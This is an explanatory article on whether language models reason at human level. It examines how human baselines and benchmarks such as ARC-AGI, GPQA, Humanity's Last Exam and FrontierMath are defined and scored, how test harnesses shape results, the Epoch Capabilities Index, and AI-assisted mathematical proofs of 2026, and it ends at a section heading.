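# Can language models reason at human level, and which kinds of reasoning may lag?

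## What would count as human-level reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers disagree about whether the models now reason as well as people do, and much of the disagreement is about what standard to use. Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026. A few days earlier, in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter had called it a category error to treat a high test score as a sign that a machine has become more human-like.

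Training begins with pretraining. The network receives a passage from a very large collection of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts and common patterns of argument, because all of these help it predict the text.

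The finished model writes its response one piece at a time, using everything it has written so far to predict the next piece. Writing out intermediate steps before the answer can therefore help. For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 may first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, so that it only has to add the two results. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, largely by rewarding it when an automatic check finds the answer correct.

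Researchers compare models with one another and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One example, cited in Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, is MMLU, which has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics from anatomy to law. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) lists among the advantages of benchmarks that anyone can repeat the test, everyone faces the same one, and it costs little to run. A score gives the share of those tasks that a model got right under the conditions of that test. Concluding that the model can reason is an inference, and it fails if, for instance, the questions were already in the training data.

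### Four choices behind "human level"

Reasoning is fairly easy to define. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. "Human level" is harder to define because it requires specifying which people and tasks to use for comparison, how reliable performance must be, and what time, tools and money are allowed. Many claims of human-level reasoning leave at least one of these unstated.

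Published standards for human-level performance differ widely in which people they use for comparison. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine as broadly capable as a person. An earlier Google DeepMind scale, the Levels of AGI, ranks systems against skilled adults. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it, a system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR recruited professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, sets a still higher standard by having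 at least two specialists attempt each task and using the better attempt as the baseline. A model could therefore meet Burnell and colleagues' standard but fall well short of the one in *TasteVal*.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose measuring AI against the whole world population. If a share *p* of that population would answer a question correctly, they set its difficulty at −log *p*. With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they estimate *p* by asking a language model to extrapolate from groups who did take the tests, such as pupils in international school surveys. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from those of its subgroups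 and report low errors for the best versions, but this does not check the estimates for the world population.

The choice of tasks matters more for models than for people because models' abilities are so uneven. Romero and colleagues note that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while leading models score 85–88%, and that models can still underperform on more realistic work. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some applications and far below people in others. It also covers her objection to the assumption that AI moves along one line from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues address this unevenness by profiling systems across ten cognitive faculties, including reasoning, learning, memory and social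 cognition. They would measure where a system falls in the human range on each, and they count a score below the median on any one as a significant weakness. Judging only mathematical reasoning would produce a verdict much sooner.

Test-makers also choose tasks based on how models perform. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, excluded any question that leading models could already answer. This guaranteed low scores at its launch in early 2025, so those scores could not show how far models were from human experts in general.

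Dependability matters because a model's output involves chance. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give "wildly different results" when it repeats a task. Scoring rules can hide this inconsistency. A model with an even chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try will average 50% with one try per puzzle, but 75% if it gets two tries and only one has to succeed. By contrast, errors accumulate over long tasks, so a model that gets each step right nine times in ten will complete ten independent steps in a row only about 35% of the time. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison repeats the task for both people and models.

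Comparisons with humans should also account for resources, including money and tools. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 a task. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that its human testers cost $17 a task, much of it the fee for turning up, and believes the true figure could be $2 to $5. If a system can search the web during a test of historical memory, the test no longer measures memory. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with its software to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent, and they recommend giving human participants the same tools. *TasteVal* does roughly that, giving its experts equal computing budgets, equal time and the same coding model.

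### A worked example: the human score on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, shows how much these choices matter. Each task presents a few pairs of coloured grids, with an unstated rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the test-taker must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of matching shape. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge.

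Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on 407 members of the public, who worked alone in 90-minute sessions for $115–150 plus $5 for each task solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that about nine or ten people tried each task, and that the designers dropped any task that fewer than two people solved within two attempts. ARC Prize lists a score of 100% for its "human panel" because of this rule, but the average tester scored 60%. The technical paper gives two more figures, which depend on how the attempts are pooled.

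| Human yardstick on ARC-AGI-2 | Human figure | A model that scores 70% is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tester | 60% | above human level |
| All attempts pooled | 66% | above human level |
| Attempts grouped by task | 75% | below human level |
| At least two people solved the task | 100% | below human level |

The 100% describes the panel as a whole, because each tester attempted only about 33 of the 1,848 puzzles. It also doesn't mean that most people can solve each task. If only a quarter of the population could solve a given puzzle, there would still be roughly a 76% chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it. Group and individual results also differ on the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten randomly assigned people, while ARC Prize puts the average human score at 64.2%.

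The 60% average may understate or overstate human ability. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they had good reason to abandon a hard puzzle and look for an easier one, and the average may understate what a patient person could do. But removing the tasks that almost nobody solved raises the average on those that remain. Estimates of the time people need also vary. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes a task, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about five minutes, and *Think Fast* (2026) uses a range from about 1.5 to 20 minutes.

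The average human score is the right standard for judging whether a model does better than a typical person at these puzzles. The panel makes sense for ARC Prize's purpose, which is to find out whether any tasks remain that people find easy and machines cannot do. But a panel of ten people with two attempts each gets up to twenty tries at a puzzle, while a single model held to the panel's standard gets two.

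### Right answers, and how a system reaches them

All of these yardsticks are behavioural. They measure whether a system gives right answers to new problems, because a model that met a question during training may only be recalling the answer. The Levels of AGI and Burnell and colleagues' framework are both based on what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. Chen and colleagues also judge by behaviour. In the passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they argue that generally intelligent machines already exist "by reasonable standards", if comparisons are fair and not biased towards humans.

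The process standard also requires a model to reach its right answers in the right way. In Riemer and Peter's example, a student who passes the bar exam has probably acquired an understanding that will carry over into legal practice, whereas a model that passes has shown that it can produce correct-looking answers. Whether a model reasons or only writes text that looks like reasoning affects how far people can trust it and how closely they must supervise it, according to the introduction to an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

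A model can meet one of these two standards without meeting the other. Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI, whose work Ananya describes, had GPT-4 and two of its predecessors multiply multi-digit numbers and checked each intermediate step. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the steps were completely wrong. This shows that a right answer alone doesn't establish how a model reached it, but the models tested are old, so the result is little evidence of what reasoning models do now.

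A defender of the behavioural standard can reply that nobody inspects the process in people either. We credit a colleague with reasoning because of what she says and does, and people too reach sound conclusions through bad reasoning. Chollet's answer is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and strong play is good evidence of that ability. The inference fails for a machine because its builders can produce skill at almost any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

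Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition takes into account the scope of tasks, the knowledge a system starts with (its priors), its experience of the tasks, and how far the test situations depart from that experience. If two systems have the same priors and the same amount of practice, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled across the scope. In his formal version, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program" during training, and the frozen program is then tested on new situations. For a game-playing network, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Most benchmarks test the skill program, but people use the results to draw conclusions about the intelligent system. The ARC puzzles are an attempt to test the intelligent system, since each one requires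 the solver to infer a new rule from a handful of examples and assumes little beyond what Chollet takes to be innate human knowledge, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry.

This proposal has drawbacks too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's definition may be so closely tied to one class of puzzle that it measures aptitude for that class, while performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. The first ARC benchmark had a weakness similar to the one described for Chollet's definition. Chollet and colleagues report that entrants to the 2020 contest together solved 49% of the benchmark's private tasks, mostly by brute-force program search, which is not what he meant by efficient learning. Chollet presents his definition as useful, not as the only valid one.

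### When the conclusion depends on values

Much everyday reasoning, unlike a grid puzzle, has no answer key. If a friend asks whether to give up a secure job to look after an ill parent, facts about money and care matter, but two sensible people who agree on every fact can still weigh duty, ambition and affection differently. Reasoning is value-laden when its conclusion depends on what is good, right or fitting, as in ethics, emotional support and much practical judgement. Both standards apply here too. A model may give a morally acceptable answer without basing it on the considerations that make it acceptable, and philosophers reserve the term moral competence for giving an acceptable answer because of those considerations.

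People who say that models lag in this area may mean any of three things. Scores may be rising, but more slowly than in mathematics. Scores may level off below the human standard, and further training of the same kind may no longer help. Or there may be no agreed measure of progress, in which case neither a rise nor a plateau would mean much.

When scores rise slowly, it is hard to tell whether systems are still improving or nearing a limit. On ARC-AGI-1, the winning score in 2020 was 20%, and the best score in early 2024 was still only around 34%, although developers had scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. By the end of 2024, methods that let a system adapt or search while working on a task had reached 55.5% in the public contest, and o3-preview had scored higher still. A plateau under one method is therefore weak evidence of a limit on all methods. Flaws in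 a test can also limit scores, since even a perfect reasoner will lose marks if some questions have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one.

The lack of an agreed measure is a different sort of difficulty, and more computing power does not solve it. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties partly because judgements of creative quality are "highly subjective". Moral and emotional questions raise the same problem when competent judges disagree. Researchers can still grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, but a rising score may show only that models have learned what the rubric's writers like.

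## How have reasoning scores changed across model generations?

Most of the evidence that models have improved comes from tests with an answer key, which avoid the dispute over what a rubric rewards. On nearly all the well-known ones, the best score has risen since 2023 from far below the human score to above it. The pace varies widely. Language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in about six months.

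### Exam questions

In 2023, developers still reported scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, according to OpenAI's technical report. Neither test now distinguishes the leading models from one another. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists a 500-question version of MATH on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, among the "legacy" evaluations that no longer count towards its index.

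Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023 as a harder replacement. It consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A chemistry question might describe a series of reactions and ask for the final product. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. In their tests, specialists answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, though they could search the whole web and spent more than half an hour on each question. The best system built on GPT-4 got 39%, only slightly better than these non-specialists.

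Leading models have reached 85–88% on the Diamond subset of GPQA, compared with about 70% for specialists, according to Romero and colleagues. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis has retired it.

The next, harder test was Humanity's Last Exam, built because models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Subject specialists around the world wrote the questions, some of which include images. Each question has one answer that is easy to check but can't be found with a quick web search.

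The best models scored under 10% on *Humanity's Last Exam* when it appeared in January 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9%, according to Artificial Analysis. Part of this rise may be due to how the questions were chosen. The exam excluded questions that earlier models could answer, so a new model of equal ability that made different mistakes would have scored higher. That effect is unlikely to account for a 45-point rise.

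The exam also mixes reasoning with recall. Artificial Analysis now uses a selection called HLE-Diamond, which it splits into 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. A model that misses a question about an obscure inscription may reason well but not know the language. The overall score doesn't separate reasoning errors from gaps in knowledge, so it is a weaker guide to reasoning than the exam's difficulty suggests.

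FrontierMath Tier 4 relies much more on reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, commissioned mathematicians to write research-level problems whose final answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. QbitAI reports that the model later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

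The two scores come from different sets of problems. Tier 4 began with 50, and Epoch published a corrected version with 43 in June 2026. This change makes little difference to the history of scores, because even if two fifths of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the launch score on the rest would still have been below 10%.

A human average would mean little on Humanity's Last Exam or Tier 4, because each contributor wrote questions in a speciality that most of the others do not share. A model that does well across all of either set covers more specialities than any individual contributor. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence than these scores of whether a model is a better mathematician than the person who wrote a given problem.

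### Puzzles and games

The ARC tests start from the other end, with tasks that ordinary people can do without specialist knowledge.

Language models at first solved almost none of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The preview of o3 then reached 76% in December 2024, at the estimated $200 a task mentioned earlier. By November 2026 several models had reached 98.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $0.17 a task, less than a thousandth of o3's estimated cost. A careful person can score far higher than the average tester's 64.2%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private set scored 97% and 98%, levels that models have now also reached.

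ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as its predecessor, but its rules are harder to infer. When ARC Prize released it in March 2025, reasoning models scored in single digits. That year's winning entry in the public contest reached 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November. Of the four human scores used for comparison on this test, only the panel's 100% is higher than Astra's.

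Small specialised systems have improved nearly as much. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, where entries must run offline. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, a figure confirmed in the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. These results cast doubt on ARC-AGI-2 as a test of general intelligence, because Chollet's objection to older benchmarks, that builders can produce skill at a single task, then applies to his own.

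ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games and gives the player no instructions. The player has to work out the goal by pressing things and seeing what changes, and then reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms by clicking their controls.

The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The median excludes people who gave up on the level, so the baseline is somewhat tougher than a typical player's performance. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve every environment, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this does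 not mean that each person can solve them all.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1% on it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists the scores that followed as 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the last score "scandalously bad and scandalously good" because it was nearly twenty times that of the model's predecessor but still far below human performance. Two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's result, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

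Models that do well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 do not always do well on the games in ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. The list does not label the test conditions for each ARC-AGI-3 score, so some of the gap may come from differences in those conditions.

The table has two rows for ARC-AGI-3 because those conditions affect its scores so much. The two rows differ in the harness, the software around a model during a test.

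| Test | People | Score at or near launch | Latest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Specialists, 65–70% | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 85–88% (leading models, as of a 2026 paper) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No useful average | Under 10% (January 2025) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No useful average | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
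| ARC-AGI-1 | Average tester, 64.2% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, 60% | Single digits (March 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Baseline: median actions of those who finish a level | Below 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | The same baseline | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

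### Two harnesses for the same games

An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, during which the harness repeatedly sends the model new requests. The harness also determines which parts of its earlier work the model still has at each request.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but the model keeps only the earlier reasoning it wrote in its notes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the model provider's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows too long, the software condenses it (called compaction) so the model can keep using what it worked out earlier.

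At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the standard run at full effort. The adapter runs also cost less, $17,332 compared with $26,098 at the highest setting, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

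Models should be compared on their standard-harness scores, since that harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Many outlets, including TNW, instead compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. This made the gain over one model generation look like 92 points. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

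Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued that the standard harness understates its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. Chollet partly agreed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every paying developer. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

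The adapter makes comparisons with people fairer than its critics allow. A person playing one of these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each move imposes a handicap that no human tester faced. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, where deciding what to remember is part of the task. The two scores measure different things, and a shortfall under the standard conditions doesn't show that a model reasons worse than a person if poor note-taking caused it.

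The latest results fit this reading. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces ARC Prize's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% and 54.9%. Faisal gives 97.5% and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's own list has only an unlabelled 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the 81.2% rests on Faisal's article. With the adapter, the best models score within about three points of the maximum, but their scores on the standard harness still span about thirty points.

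ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI models. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize still declines to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks.

### One scale for many tests

No single test in the table covers the whole period since GPT-4. GPQA is too easy for 2026 models, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on Tier 4. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests to cover the full period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

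The idea comes from school testing, where statisticians need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Suppose some 2024 models took both an easy test and a hard one. Their results show how much harder the second test is, which lets researchers compare a 2023 model that took only the easy test with a 2026 model that took only the hard one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

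performance(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability moves above or below that level. Epoch's software estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known scores, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch then rescales the results so that GPT-5 has a value of 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130. Those two values are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

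Epoch's example compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. A steady rise in capability can therefore produce a sudden jump in scores on a test with a steep slope, which partly explains why models seem to master some benchmarks so suddenly.

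Raw scores need adjusting before they are compared. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that a score no better than guessing counts as zero, so a raw 70% on a four-option test like GPQA would become 60%. Where Epoch knows that some questions are faulty, it also rescales the results so that the best achievable score counts as 100%.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch analysis with data to December 2025, estimates that the best score on this scale rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of around 8 points a year. In the ARC-AGI example, going from 20% to 80% would have taken about 20 months at the old rate and takes about 10 at the new one. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held but not increased. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in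 March 2023, and Epoch puts GPT-6 Astra at 167. Predicting whether the trend will continue requires evidence about computing power and data that the index does not include.

Epoch acknowledges the index's weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks, which makes the index overstate what the model can do. Some older scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, though Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The index also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, a condition that is harder to meet as older tests saturate. At an index score of 167, the formula predicts about 85% on WeirdML but about 99% on ARC-AGI, where a few more index points would barely change the result.

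A more basic objection is to using a single number. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and hardly better than chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models show the reverse. One scale can't place people above models on the first kind of test and below them on the second, so the post uses four skill axes instead. "Almost perfectly" overstates how well people do, since ARC Prize's average tester scored 64.2%, but the contrast is real. The ECI is good for measuring how fast models have improved relative to one another but poor for deciding when they reached human level, because that date depends on the kind of task.

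### What the old tests no longer measure

Epoch's essay of May 2026 attributes the saturation of reasoning tests to how people have usually built them. The questions are text-only, the answers are easy to grade, an expert needs at most a few hours, and experts do better than models. According to the essay, tests built this way have become too easy for the leading models in science, mathematics and coding, so new tests must give up at least one of these four conditions.

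Beyond text-only tasks, Epoch's author thinks models lag behind in visual and spatial reasoning, though they are improving quickly. The essay's evidence is a small test from a staff retreat. Epoch's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40%. The team had no proper human baseline, but a few informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

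Longer tasks are another place to look for tests that models still fail. The essay separates tasks that require holding a lot of text in view from those that require reasoning over a long stretch of work. On GraphWalks, a test of the first kind, Claude Mythos scored 80% where earlier models had stayed below 40%, so such tests may not stay hard for much longer. The essay sees more room in games such as Magic: The Gathering, a card game that people get good at over many matches. It describes the evidence that models improve from match to match in the same way as negative but patchy. Models may also still be unable to complete very large programming jobs, such as writing a compiler that matches the ones programmers commonly use.

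Test-makers can also set problems that no human has solved. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects unsolved questions whose solutions a program could check. Optimisation tasks, such as making a program faster or training a better model, similarly leave room to improve on the human record. These tests can show that a model has surpassed people at those tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether it still falls short of them elsewhere.

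The essay says that ARC-AGI and video-game tests arguably fit its multimodal category, and that models had not yet saturated every expert-level technical benchmark. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4 and, with the provider's harness, on ARC-AGI-3. That supports Epoch's diagnosis of the old recipe, but it also suggests that easing one condition may keep a test unsaturated for only months. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in early 2027. Faisal says the new test will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

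Strong models still get some simple questions wrong. An Epoch writer reports that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one of his favourite GSM8K questions, and that some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. He compares these errors to human cognitive biases and thinks they are getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, a collection of such trick questions, models have come close to the average human score. He doubts that these errors matter much in practice, since a model working on a larger task may catch its own mistake. This is a guess, and it needs evidence about how reliable models are.

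The remaining option is to accept answers that are hard to grade. Epoch takes as its model the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. It proposes entering AI work in other contests that people already judge, such as best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story competitions. Artificial Analysis has moved partly in this direction. In version 5.0 of its index, tests graded at least partly by rubric carry 35% of the weight, and most of the others require the model to carry out a task with software tools. Models still have plenty of room to improve on some of these tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line jobs, ASCII.jp reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

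The rapid rise in scores since 2023 is not evidence that models have improved at tasks such as writing a short story or advising someone who is deciding whether to leave a marriage, because none of the scores in the table came from tasks like these. Judges have far fewer shared standards for grading them than Olympiad juries have for proofs. Those juries have decades of practice and usually agree on what a proof is worth.

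## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show?

Between May and November 2026, language models helped settle several mathematical questions that had been open for decades. These results are a different kind of evidence from benchmark scores, because the people who set benchmark problems, even those in FrontierMath Tier 4, already knew the answers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the first complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

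### From Erdős to Riemann

In February, OpenAI was still testing an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that their creators had already solved (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). On 20 May the company announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this the first "somewhat famous" problem that a language model resolved.

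On 19 July Alpöge posted a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a system of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he had used Claude Fable 5 and that several independent mathematicians have since verified the result.

Anthropic's first attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed but produced a useful result. In August, Claude raised the share of the relevant points proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches, while the staff did little more than encourage it. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect these techniques to lead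 to a proof.

In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether smooth flows can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can "blow up" when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, giving it infinite speed at some points, and the company says that Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof, according to Scientific American. The effort took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

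Willison notes on his blog that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had by then worked on the problem for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began work on its proof after learning of their method, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, people also supplied some of the direction for OpenAI's proof.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced "a broad range of new mathematical results". Understanding AI counts 706 results, but reports describing OpenAI's repository agree on 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* groups these into 372 families of related results. It also reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing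 each.

One manuscript claimed to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

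The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about how evenly prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a method that Gauss devised estimates about 78,627, as Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, explains. Riemann connected the size of such errors to the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

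and extends to complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the error in estimating the number of primes below *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

### What Lean can and cannot check

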